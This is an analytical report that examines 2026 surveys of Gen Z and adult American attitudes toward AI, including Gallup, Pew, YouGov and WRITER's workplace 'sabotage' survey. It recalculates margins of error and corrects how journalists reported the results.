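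Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) describes daily AI users' anger and anxiety as statistically similar to the year before. The nine-point rise in anger across Gen Z must therefore have come mostly from people who use AI less. Daily users look more disappointed than rebellious, which supports the ambivalence reading but gives little reason to expect that experience with AI will improve public opinion. A later survey, reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), points the same way. The share of adults who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, but the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in one year.

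### Chatbot use in the wider population

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, finishing the day before Gallup began. According to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of adults used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 24% used them every day. Among those under 30, 66% used them and 31% did so daily. In 2024, 33% of all adults and 55% of those under 30 had used a chatbot.

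Pew changed the wording of its question between those surveys. In 2024, it asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, and in 2026 it asked whether people ever use them. The older wording could count people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so the change probably did not cause the increase and may have made it look smaller.

Pew's figures also fit the plateau that Gallup found. ChatGPT use rose over the past year in every adult age group except the youngest, where it was already 61%. People aged 30 to 49 are now nearly as likely as younger adults to use chatbots, and 34% of them do so daily, a slightly higher share than among adults under 30.

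Adults under 30 were also the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting AI to harm society. Landymore (2026) focused on this pessimism in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, a Futurism article on the same poll, and concluded that wide adoption wasn't helping AI's reputation. But Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist who worked on a Quinnipiac University poll in March, said in the report carried by Michigan Public that "people are not rejecting AI." He thought they had started asking questions because the initial excitement had passed.

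### The sabotage survey

Several of the backlash articles reported that 44% of young workers were sabotaging their employers' AI plans. If that were true, it would be hard to call them merely wary. The figure comes from a survey of 1,200 top executives and 1,200 employees in the United States and Europe, which WRITER, which sells AI, and the research agency Workplace Intelligence ran between December 17, 2025, and January 25, 2026. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reported the figure in Fortune the day before Gallup published its survey.

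WRITER's survey could not have measured refusal to use AI across the workforce. According to the method note in its press release, employees qualified only if they already used generative AI at work, so the supposed saboteurs among them were all AI users.

The release's examples of sabotage are entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools, and refusing to use AI. A worker who pastes a contract into her own ChatGPT account may be breaking company rules, but she is using more AI than her employer allows. Angelo also mentioned workers who tampered with performance reviews or deliberately produced poor work to make AI look ineffective. Those acts are sabotage, but neither the release nor his article breaks the 44% down by type of act.

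In an earlier edition of the survey, 31% of staff admitted to something on the list, according to Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI*. Only about one in ten had deliberately lowered the quality of their work, tampered with performance metrics or refused to use AI. If the same ratio held for Gen Z in 2026, about 14% would have resisted in that stronger sense.

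The results also did not show a surge of resistance. The figure for all employees was 29% in 2026, two points lower than in the earlier edition. The Gen Z figure rose from 41% to 44%, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans*, but that increase could easily be chance. Gen Z made up 20% of the combined sample of executives and employees, according to WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026). If the proportion was similar among employees alone, the 44% is a share of about 240 people across eight countries.

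WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) also reports that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, but only 29% had committed any sabotage, which is supposed to include entering such information. Perhaps only the sabotage question asked about intent. If so, much of the behavior listed as sabotage was ordinary carelessness or impatience.

Angelo's headline attributed the sabotage to fear of losing jobs, but only 30% of workers who admitted sabotage gave that reason, and that figure covers all ages. Other reasons included security risks (28%), a loss of creativity or value (26%) and a badly executed company strategy (26%). In the same survey, 80% of Gen Z workers said they trusted AI more than their manager for some tasks, such as career advice, which would be surprising if they were sabotaging it.

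WRITER has a commercial interest in the finding. It sells businesses an AI system that its chief customer officer says comes with "full IT supervision and control", and executives who believe that staff are leaking data into public chatbots have a reason to buy one. The company's article on the survey discusses sabotage and data breaches, then turns to the product, which it says earns customers an average return of 333%. In Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* of the project, the client praises the agency's ability to "plug into the zeitgeist". Both firms benefit when a survey makes headlines, though this doesn't mean that anyone invented the numbers.

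In May, Fortune (2026) reported on another Workplace Intelligence survey, for the software company GoTo, in which 62% of Gen Z workers admitted relying on AI too much. Some people may both rely on AI and break their company's rules about it, which is a problem for managers but not a rebellion against the technology.

### Whether use shows approval

People who freely choose a product usually think it is worth having. Use is weaker evidence of that when a school or employer requires the product, and weaker still when everyone else's use puts those who abstain at a disadvantage. Landymore noted that many people have to use AI at work, where their bosses are often keener on it than they are.

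The pressure on students to use AI comes largely from competition. *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune, cites an annual study by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on higher education. In that study, 57% of American college students used AI in their coursework at least weekly. Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Rogelberg that the students she studied feared AI would stunt their critical thinking. They kept using it because "the cost of not using it felt higher to them", as classmates would get ahead and the job market already looked precarious.

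Jacob Shelley, who teaches health law at Western University, believed that many of his students had used AI to cheat on a final exam. But he saw such cheating as a survival tactic that students might resent, not as an endorsement of AI. In a report that Axios cited in April, a 20-year-old at the University of North Carolina said she felt she had to learn AI to stay competitive, even if doing so conflicted with her ethics.

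A student in this position could wish that chatbots did not exist and still use one the night before a deadline. She might gladly stop if all her classmates did, but stopping alone would lower her marks. Her use shows that AI is worth her while given what others do, but not whether she is glad of it or how she would vote on a data center.

But compulsion doesn't explain all of young people's AI use. Pew Research Center found that 33% of adults under 30 used chatbots for fun or entertainment, 30% for diet and fitness information, and 20% for emotional support or advice, none of which teachers or employers demand. Some colleges even discourage AI use. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) reports a complaint from Olivia Malone, a University of Arizona graduate, that her university discouraged students from using AI and penalized them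 for it, then invited a champion of AI to address them. Only about half of the pupils in the Gallup survey agreed that they would need AI for further study or their careers. Young people seem to use AI partly under pressure and partly by choice, and often the same person does both.

### The industry and the optimists

Axios reported on May 17 that executives at several leading AI companies regarded AI as being as inevitable as the rise of the internet. Rahul Vohra, the email executive who said he did not see the hostility, may have described his own experience accurately. A company that judges opinion by its customers hears mostly from people who chose the product, and usage figures don't record how many of them resent it.

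The industry leaders whom Dupré quoted had noticed the criticism before Gallup published its 2026 survey. In January, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the backlash "extremely hurtful" and blamed "doomers" for spreading a negative story about AI. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had written the previous fall that it "cracks me up" to hear people call AI underwhelming. In February, OpenAI's Sam Altman found public adoption "surprisingly slow" given what the technology could do. When Dario Amodei, the head of rival Anthropic, repeated his warning of a serious employment crisis, Altman called it "fear-based marketing", according to Axios.

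Responding to the claim that AI is inevitable, Avriel Epps, an assistant professor at the University of California, Riverside, told Axios by email that the underlying technology was here to stay, but she did not think it had to become indispensable, replace humans or enter every part of life. Hrynowski's phrase is consistent with this distinction, since people can accept that AI will exist and still object to where they encounter it. By July, technology leaders had softened their pitch and were talking more about AI assisting workers than replacing them, Stewart and Tanner observed. They thought this missed the point, because young people wanted legal protections and would not be satisfied by better public relations.

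A few young people defended the optimistic view. Ethan Tran, a student at Davidson College in North Carolina, warned in the Wall Street Journal that economic anxiety could "curdle into existential melodrama". The Week quoted his advice to look for opportunities in the transformation instead of hiding from it. Huang had given Carnegie Mellon's graduates a similar message on May 10. *Your Career Starts at the Beginning of the AI Revolution* (Leib, 2026), a post on Nvidia's company blog, quotes him as saying, "No generation has entered the world with more powerful tools." He received a few ovations, according to *Commencement x AI, Carnegie Mellon edition* (techyes, 2026), a copy of a short item from The Verge.

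Audiences elsewhere reacted badly to the same advice. In Tennessee, record executive Scott Borchetta told the students booing him, "You can hear me now, or you can pay me later." At Marquette University in Milwaukee, students petitioned against Chris Duffey, who promotes AI for the software company Adobe. He spoke anyway, but his message was fairly gentle. He told graduates that innovation reveals what can be done and that only they can decide what should be.

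Sami Wargo, a digital media graduate, booed him. She told Hollingsworth and Gecker that she had applied for about 30 jobs without getting one, and that many ads asked for applicants who could "collaborate with AI". She didn't know what the phrase meant, and most of her classes had banned AI.

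## Whether the survey supports what was written about it

Both the backlash and ambivalence readings assume that young Americans grew angrier about AI between March 2025 and March 2026. The evidence is that the share reporting anger rose from 22% to 31% between two samples, each subject to sampling error. Gallup calls the change significant without showing the calculation, but readers can check it using the published margins of error.

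### Testing the rise in anger

The calculation starts from each survey's effective sample size, the equivalent number of people in a simple random sample. Turning the margin-of-error formula around, with p set at one half, gives

effective sample size = 0.25 × (1.96 / margin)²

For 2026 this gives an effective sample size of about 740, and Gallup's 2025 margin of 2.4 points gives about 1,670. Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, a polling firm's online calculator, calculates the same quantity by dividing the number of respondents by the design effect, which is about 2.1 here.

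The standard error of the change describes how far apart two surveys typically land by luck alone:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and n₁ are the share and effective sample size in 2025, and p₂ and n₂ are those for 2026. For anger, the standard error is 1.0 point in 2025 and 1.7 points in 2026, which gives 2.0 points for the change. The nine-point rise is about four and a half times as large. If anger had not changed, two such surveys would differ by at least that much less than once in 100,000 tries. Multiplying the standard error of the change by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.9 points, so the true rise was probably between 5 and 13 points.

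The same calculation for other results, all from the full samples, gives:

| Result | Change in points | Margin on the change | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes them angry | +9 | 3.9 | yes |
| AI makes them excited | −14 | 3.8 | yes |
| AI makes them hopeful | −9 | 3.5 | yes |
| AI makes them anxious | +1 | 4.3 | no |
| They use AI at least weekly | +4 | 4.3 | no, but only just |
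| AI will hurt their ability to think carefully | −7 | 4.3 | yes |

Weekly use rose four points in the survey. Chance could explain that rise, so "steady" is a fair description, but the figures are also compatible with a true rise of eight points. Young people may therefore have been using AI noticeably more while liking it less, which affects the ambivalence reading.

The fall in the last row is more than three standard errors, which counts against Gallup's statement that concern about critical thinking has not changed significantly. Gallup may have meant the share who expect AI to help them think, which rose by an amount small enough to be due to chance. Either way, the share of young people who expect AI to harm their thinking seems to have fallen, although journalists cited the survey for bad news about AI.

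Rounding and age could both make the rise in anger look bigger than it was. Rounding could turn a rise of eight points into one of nine. The generation was also a year older, which might add two points if anger grows with age as steeply as anxiety did in 2025. Subtracting three points for both leaves six, which is still three standard errors. If some panel members answered both surveys, the real margin of error is probably smaller than the one calculated here.

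Gallup also added curiosity to the list of feelings in 2026. Respondents who have just said AI makes them curious may feel less need to say it excites them, so the new item could explain a little of the fall in excitement. It is harder to see why adding curiosity would make anyone report more anger.

The share of young people who said AI made them angry rose from 22% in 2025 to 31% in 2026, an increase of about two-fifths, which isn't trivial. The size of the increase matters because, as Langer Research warns, a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference statistically significant.

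### Daily users

The figures for daily users are much less precise. Daily users made up 22% of the 2026 sample, or about 350 people, with an effective sample size of roughly 160. The 2025 survey had about 660 daily users, with an effective sample size of about 320.

Gallup reports that 18% of daily users felt angry in 2026 and that this was statistically similar to the year before, but it has not published the 2025 figure. With samples of this size, the standard error of the change is about 3.5 points and the margin of error is about 7. The share could therefore have risen from 12% to 18% and still have counted as "statistically similar". If the true share had risen by nine points, as it did across Gen Z as a whole, a survey this size would have had about a one in four chance of not detecting the change.

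The figures can still be reported. Pew Research Center adds error bars to its charts when a subgroup's effective sample size is below 100, and withholds results when it is below 50 or when fewer than 100 people answered. Gallup's sample of daily AI users is above both limits. But "similar" here means Gallup could not detect a change, which is weaker than finding there was none.

In Gallup's 2025 report, 29% of daily users reported anxiety, compared with 28% in 2026. There is no sign of a rise, though the margin of error on the change is more than eight points.

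The survey better supports the claim that they lost enthusiasm. The 18-point fall in excitement is about twice its margin of error. The 11-point fall in hopefulness exceeds its margin by less than two points. A result that close calls for some caution because Gallup compared so many answers, and about one comparison in 20 will exceed its margin by chance.

The uncertainty doesn't overturn the conclusion that most of the new anger came from people who use AI less. Daily users are such a small part of the generation that even a seven-point rise in anger among them would account for only about a point and a half of the nine-point overall rise.

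### Where Gallup contradicts itself

Gallup describes daily users' anger and anxiety as unchanged in its findings, but eight pages later, in its advice to schools and employers, it writes that "negative sentiment is rising even among frequent users". Hrynowski went further, telling The 74 that members of the "super user group" were much less excited and hopeful, "and they are more angry".

Three explanations could reconcile these statements. The share of daily users who feel angry may have risen by a few points, too few to be statistically significant, and Hrynowski may have been describing the raw numbers. "Frequent users" may include people who use AI weekly, for whom Gallup published no comparison with 2025. Or Gallup's writers may use "negative sentiment" loosely, to include a loss of positive feeling. The last explanation seems most likely for the written report, because they wrote in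 its summary that "negative emotions have intensified" and then gave the fall in excitement as their first example.

Despite the contradiction, the survey supports Gallup's practical advice that handing out AI tools won't be enough to win young people over. Daily users' excitement fell, which supports the advice whether or not their anger rose. But a journalist who read only the closing pages, or only the interview, could reasonably report that the heaviest users were getting angrier, and the published results don't establish that.

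Gallup's summary contains another overstatement, which Futurism quoted. It describes Gen Z as unconvinced that AI improves "creativity, critical thinking or even efficiency". But a majority still agreed that AI tools can help them work faster.

Lichtenberg's claim that young people feel worse the more they engage with AI gets the pattern in the survey backward. He also wrote that daily users had seen bigger drops than nonusers. For excitement, that is true in percentage points but not in proportion. The share of nonusers who felt excited fell by more than half, from one in ten in 2025 to 4% in 2026, while the share of daily users who felt excited fell by a little under a third.

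### Percentages, bases and the people in the middle

Futurism wrote on April 15 that excitement had dropped "14 percent" and hopefulness "nine percent", and Tangermann repeated the second figure on May 1. Both falls were in percentage points. A nine percent fall from 27% would have left hopefulness at about 25%, but it fell to 18%, a third below its earlier level. The mistake understates the decline, so correcting it strengthens Futurism's case.

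Another correction to the same article weakens it. Futurism reported that 80% of young people said using AI as a shortcut "makes learning more difficult". Gallup had asked how likely this was in the future, and more than half of that 80% chose only "somewhat likely". Gallup's own news article was also careless, because it applies the answer to "using AI tools" in general, although the question described AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster.

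The survey found that 48% of employed Gen Zers thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits. News coverage changed this finding more than any other. The 74 attributed the view to "respondents" and Futurism to young people, though both kept the reference to the workforce. Goldberg dropped that too, telling New York Times readers that almost half of Gen Z "say the risks outweigh the benefits". Chugani then wrote in *The anti AI rebellion surfacing in America*, a column in Hong Kong's The Standard, that about half of Gen Z fear the risks are higher than the benefits. Goldberg's column may well have been the source, since Chugani goes on to cite a Stanford study by way of the New York Times.

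This error does change what the figure can support. Gallup published no answer to the question for Gen Z as a whole. Many of the people left out were pupils, who in 2025 felt far less anxious about AI than Gen Z adults did, so the figure for all of Gen Z might well have been lower. Omitting the words "in the workforce" matters too, because a young accountant could expect AI to eliminate jobs and still welcome it in medicine or at home. Goldberg's column is largely about work and economic insecurity, and the correct figure would have supported that argument nearly as well.

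The 11-point rise since 2025 is probably real. Gallup doesn't say how many respondents had jobs, but even if only half of those who had left school were employed in each year, the margin of error on the change would be about eight points. The size of the rise is less certain, because the wording changed from "workplace" to "workforce" and the two reports describe the people who were asked the question differently. Under its chart, the 2025 report describes them as Gen Z adults, although its text calls them workers, while the 2026 report describes them as employed Gen Zers.

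Axios explained the boos in Florida with the line "Only 18% feel hopeful". The figure is accurate, but readers may misread the other 82%, who include people who chose the neutral answer as well as people who despair of AI. Even among daily users in 2026, 62% did not say that AI made them hopeful, and few of them are probably hostile to a product they use every day.

Walsh's article in Education Week opens by reporting that anger and anxiety are both growing, but only anger rose in the survey. Anxiety was already high, so the slip makes the change look broader than it was without much altering the picture of how young people feel.

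Some mistakes don't affect the argument. Breitbart's version of the Axios story placed Eric Schmidt's speech at Arizona State University, but Goldberg, Axios and an article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *From graduation boos to voter unease* (2026), all name the University of Arizona. The Axios newsletter version (2026), sent on a Monday, dated the speech to "yesterday", but Schmidt had spoken on the Friday.

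It mattered more that Breitbart left out Axios's note that opinion was more positive worldwide. Without that note, a reader can easily mistake an American mood for a global one. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) later supported the note, reporting in September that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, although people in Western countries expressed high levels of worry.

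### Two headlines for one survey

Gallup and its sponsors announced the same results in different terms. Gallup's headline was "Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs". The Walton Family Foundation's was "Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates and Workplace Fears Mount".

Skepticism fits the lower expectations of AI at work and in learning, and the rise in anger gives "resentment" some support. But resentment implies a grievance, and the question about anger didn't cover whether respondents blamed anyone. Futurism's article quoted the foundation's other strong phrase, "outright anger", in a way that a reader could mistake for the survey's wording.

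The sponsors' language changed a lot in a year. The release for Gallup's 2025 survey described Gen Z as "diving headfirst into the AI era" because 47% used generative AI weekly. In 2026 the figure was 51%, but the foundation wrote of stagnation. Such a small increase can disappoint people who expected more, but someone who read only the two releases might think fewer young people were using AI than before.

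The 2026 release also states that students are becoming more skeptical about AI in the classroom, but neither the release nor the full report gives a figure for that. The release does report that more students suspect their classmates of using AI when they shouldn't, but that is a different complaint.

Gallup's milder version sometimes understates the change. Gallup opens its news article by saying that daily users "have not become more positive", which understates an 18-point fall in excitement, though it says plainly further down that their positivity had declined. On the whole, Gallup's headline is still the better guide to the data, and many of the stronger phrases in the coverage came from the sponsors or from journalists.

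### What it cannot show about the country

The corrections so far don't undermine the claim that young Americans became angrier and less enthusiastic about AI in the year to March 2026. The survey gives much less support to claims about Americans as a whole.

Axios wrote that dislike of AI spans the generations, and Goldberg wrote that young people dislike it most. The survey can't support either claim because it included nobody older than 29. Both writers cited other polls for these claims. Even within Gen Z, only a minority of respondents were angry about AI.

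Gallup's published results also contain nothing on data centers, regulation or voting, and many of the respondents were too young to vote. A 20-year-old who is angry about AI might want Congress to restrict it, want her college to stop accusing her of cheating with it, or want nothing done.

Two yearly surveys are also weak evidence of a trend. Pew Research Center advises that almost any two polls are insufficient for measuring a change in an election race, and that a real change should show up in other surveys. Relative to the margin of error, the rise in anger is far larger than the small shifts Pew had in mind. Still, two surveys can't show whether opinion of AI was still worsening in the spring or had dropped suddenly in, say, the fall of 2025 and then stopped falling. Other pollsters have since found movement in the same direction. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*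 (Park, 2026), an August analysis for Pew, for example, found that young adults' concern was rising.

Gallup finished its interviews on March 4, more than five weeks before the attack on Altman's home and more than two months before the booing in Florida. The survey could still help explain the boos, because people can bring an existing mood to a graduation ceremony. But it can't show that opinion hardened during April and May, when journalists presented it alongside those events as part of a growing backlash. It also can't identify who was booing. Hrynowski told Axios that the oldest members of Gen Z were the angriest, which would fit a crowd of new graduates, but Gallup's published results don't break anger down by age.

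## Whether most Americans oppose AI and whether the young oppose it most

Claims that the whole country has turned against AI depend on polls of adults, and in May journalists repeatedly cited the Economist/YouGov poll. YouGov surveyed 1,549 adult citizens from May 9 to 11 and found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace was right and 2% thought it was too slow. YouGov reports a margin of error of 3.5 points, but its panel is opt-in, so that margin depends heavily on the weighting.

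### The question about speed

In the May poll, Economist/YouGov (2026) asked, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and offered only those three answers, so people without an opinion could not say so. From May 29 to June 1, Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 people a similar question, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?", and included "Don't know" among the answers. Pew Research Center also let people say they were unsure when it asked about AI's speed in February.

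| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure | Too fast, leaving out the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |

Between the two YouGov polls, the share who thought AI was moving too fast fell by six points, slightly more than chance would usually explain. The added "Don't know" option probably accounts for most of the fall. If the 12% who chose it had divided like everyone else, 74% would have said "too quickly", and the same adjustment raises Pew's 63% to 75%. This adjustment is rough, because people without an opinion might have picked the middle answer if pressed. But the three polls show no sign that concern about AI's speed grew between February and early June, when the Gallup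 survey was released, the speeches were booed and most of the backlash articles appeared.

Other differences between the YouGov questions could have had small effects. The later wording names both extremes but not the middle, which may have drawn a few people away from "about the right pace". The order also changed: in early May the question about speed was the first on AI, after questions about immigration, guns and affirmative action, while in the later poll it followed a question about whether AI could think and reason better than humans.

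People can think AI is moving too fast without opposing it. A teacher, for example, might want AI but also want it to slow down so that schools can catch up. In the May poll, 71% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast and 51% were pessimistic about its long-term impact on society, so at least 20% thought it was moving too fast without being pessimistic. Similarly, in a survey from March 31 to April 2, YouGov (2026) found that 75% of Americans wanted AI to be more regulated, but only 46% expected its effects on society to be negative.

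In the poll that ended on June 1, YouGov also showed people remarks by well-known figures without naming the speakers. Of those polled, 65% agreed with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine, and 54% agreed with OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI will change jobs much as earlier tools did. Only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone will die. Opt-in respondents tend to agree with whatever they are shown, so all three figures may be somewhat high. Even so, many of the people who said AI was moving too fast must also have agreed with Pichai.

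Axios had compared AI to a political candidate losing in a landslide, and the May poll allows a rough test of the comparison because YouGov also asked about real politicians. Fewer respondents were pessimistic about AI (51%) than had an unfavorable view of President Trump (57%), the Democratic Party (56%) or the Republican Party (58%). But only 25% were optimistic about AI, while Trump and the parties each had favorable ratings of between 35% and 38%. Another 24% were not sure what they thought of AI. On these figures, AI would lose an election with an unusually large number of voters undecided, although optimism about a technology is not quite the same as a good opinion of a politician.

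### When opinion turned

Axios also reported that negative views of AI in other YouGov polling had risen from 34% "three years ago" to just over 50%. YouGov has a polling series on whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative, but its 34% figure dates from the end of 2024, about a year and a half before the article.

| YouGov survey | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 34% | 35% |
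| March 5–7, 2025 | 40% | 30% |
| April 2025 | 41% | – |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 47% | 26% |
| January 8–10, 2026 | 49% | 26% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 46% | 31% |

None of these results is above 49%. Axios may have used a later result, or the 51% who were pessimistic in the May poll, though that figure came from a different question. If its 34% was the December 2024 figure, opinion turned about twice as fast as Axios reported.

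However, nearly all of the rise came before July 2025. YouGov (2025) described a steady increase from December 2024 to June 2025, and since then the negative share has gone from 47% to 49% and then to 46%. Each survey had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of roughly four points, so those later changes could easily be chance. By this measure, Americans' negative views of AI had leveled off nine months before Gallup published its Gen Z survey.

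Frequent users also became more negative about AI. In March 2025, YouGov found that 17% of people who used AI at least weekly expected its effects on society to be negative. By June, 27% did. The rise is slightly larger than chance would explain in groups of that size. In June, 51% of these users still expected positive effects. Gallup found a similar pattern among daily users.

Other pollsters have found that opinion turned against AI at different times. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and it varies the order of the first two answers. The share who are more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as people got to know ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew's latest survey, from June 22 to 28, 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin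 of error of 1.8 points. Park reports that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both.

Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University showed a third pattern. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup therefore wrote that attitudes had been improving but that the improvement had lost momentum. But it is equally true that Americans were no more negative in 2026 than in 2023.

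Semafor presented the Bentley-Gallup result as part of a shift also evident in other surveys. A Quinnipiac University poll in March also found a shift. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans in that poll said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg calls that an "11%" increase since April 2025, which presumably means 11 points. But in Pew's series the share who were more concerned than excited rose only two points between June 2025 and June 2026, and YouGov's figures were flat over most of the same period.

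Timing may explain some of the disagreement. YouGov's negative share rose between April and June 2025, so a comparison starting in April would show a larger increase than one starting in June. Timing cannot explain all of it, because Pew's figure hardly moved in the months when YouGov's rose most. The public was already uneasy about AI in 2023, but the surveys disagree on whether adults as a whole became more hostile in the year before the backlash stories.

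### How many are negative

Madison Mills, who wrote the "hate wave" article, told the Detroit radio station WJR, "It's literally pick your poll". She had a point in that negative answers outnumber positive ones in every 2026 national poll with a question about AI's effect on society. Negative answers are a majority in some of these polls but not in others.

An NBC News poll in March had some of the worst results for AI. WJR reports that 57% of voters polled thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite, and that only 26% viewed AI positively. Fortune (2026) noted that AI still rated better than the Democratic Party, which 52% of the same voters viewed negatively.

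The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania got a much milder result. In June and July, it asked 1,320 people what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Of these, 39% expected a negative impact, 18% expected a positive one, and 35% thought the good and bad would be equal.

The table sets these polls side by side. "Middle" means an answer such as "equally positive and negative" or "neither".

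| Poll (2026) | Respondents | What it measured | Negative | Positive | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, as reported by WJR, March | voters | whether risks outweigh benefits | 57% | 34% | none reported |
| Quinnipiac, as reported by Bloomberg, March | Americans | harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | – | none reported |
| Economist/YouGov, May | 1,549 citizens | pessimism or optimism about the long term | 51% | 25% | not offered |
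| Park, June | 3,488 adults | concern or excitement | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| YouGov, March–April | 1,099 citizens | effects on society | 46% | 31% | 17% |
| Pew Research Center, February | 5,119 adults | impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 people | impact on the country over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Gallup and Bentley | adults | whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 9% | 52% |

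In the three polls where no middle answer appears, between 51% and 57% of respondents are negative about AI. Where people could choose a middle answer, up to half do, and the negative share is usually between 39% and 46%. Pew's question about concern and excitement is the exception, perhaps because people can be concerned about a technology and still expect it to do more good than harm.

The answer options affect the positive share even more. In a separate poll from March 6 to 9, The Economist and YouGov asked whether AI's effects on society would be entirely positive, mostly positive, equally positive and negative, mostly negative or entirely negative. According to YouGov (2026), 47% chose a negative answer and 16% a positive one. About three weeks later, YouGov offered "very" and "somewhat" in place of "entirely" and "mostly", and "neither positive nor negative" as the middle answer. The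 negative share was almost the same, at 46%, but the positive share was 31%. Apparently, many people are willing to call AI's effects "somewhat positive" but not "mostly positive".

The table has no question on whether people oppose AI. A yes would be hard to interpret anyway, since a person might object to AI in hiring and still use it to plan dinner. The polls show that a minority of Americans expect good things from AI, a larger share expect bad things, and a great many expect some of each.

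### Society and their own lives

People are less pessimistic about how AI will affect them personally. In the spring YouGov survey, 31% expected its effects on their own lives to be positive and 28% expected them to be negative. In the Economist/YouGov poll that ended on June 1, the figures were 37% and 35%. Both are even splits, given the margins of error. In the June poll, 41% were negative about AI's effect on the economy and only 17% were positive.

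On many other topics too, YouGov has found that Americans are more cheerful about their own lives than about other Americans' lives. In the spring survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot.

Pew's respondents were somewhat more negative. In February, 31% expected AI to be bad for them personally over the next 20 years, and 23% expected it to be good. Negative answers led by eight points, compared with 24 points when Pew asked about society.

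The Quinnipiac result is hard to reconcile with these. If 55% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, opinion is not evenly split. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, which may have pushed some people toward "harm", but that can't fully explain the difference, because slightly more than half of the YouGov respondents who took a side were positive. YouGov's opt-in respondents may also be more comfortable with new technology than the average American. The even split is therefore less certain than Pew and YouGov's shared finding that people worry more about AI's effect on society than on themselves.

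### Republicans and Democrats

Axios was right that negative views cross party lines. Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast in the May poll, and five points more likely in the poll that ended on June 1. In the Annenberg survey, negative expectations outnumbered positive ones among Democrats (41% to 15%), independents (46% to 11%) and Republicans (36% to 22%), although the survey included only 157 independents.

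The parties differ more over what to expect from AI than over its speed. YouGov reports that 59% of Democrats were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact in May, compared with 46% of Republicans. In the June poll, 46% of Republicans expected AI to be good for them personally and 28% expected it to be bad, while Democrats and independents were more likely to expect it to be bad than good. The 68% and 77% that Axios quoted count a Republican who thinks AI is moving too fast but will help her personally in the same way as a Democrat who expects it to do harm.

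Republicans also have more confidence in the companies that use AI, but their confidence is falling. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group. Among all adults, it fell from 31% to 27%.

### Young and old

Polls of adults of all ages give mixed support to Goldberg's claim that the young dislike AI most. The table shows the share of each age group that chose the negative answer.

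| What it measured | Poll (2026) | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, May | 64% | 79% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | Pew, February | 61–65% in every age group | 61–65% in every age group |
| More concerned than excited | Park, June | 55% | 59% |
| Negative effects on society | YouGov (2026), January | 56% | 50% |
| Negative impact on society over 20 years | Pew, February | 48% | 35% |
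| Negative impact on them personally over 20 years | Pew, February | 37% | 28% |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup and Bentley | 47% | – (all adults: 39%) |
| AI is "mostly bad" | New York Times poll of voters, May | 47% | lower |

The first two rows are about the current speed of AI. The third is about the balance of a person's feelings, which is closest to what Gallup asked Gen Z. The next three are predictions, and the last two are overall judgments. Young people are the most negative in their predictions and, as far as the published figures show, in their overall judgments. They are not the most negative about speed, and they are about as concerned as the oldest group.

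In the May poll, people under 30 were also the age group most optimistic about AI's long-term effects, at 33%, compared with 19% of those aged 45 to 64. They were the most likely to expect economic gains that benefit everyone, although most of them thought this unlikely. But in a January survey of the same panel, 56% of people under 30 expected AI's effects on society to be negative, more than in any other age group, and 23% expected them to be positive. That survey included only 293 people under 30, so its figures for that group could be off by seven or eight points. Both the age differences in January and most of the apparent change by May could be due to chance.

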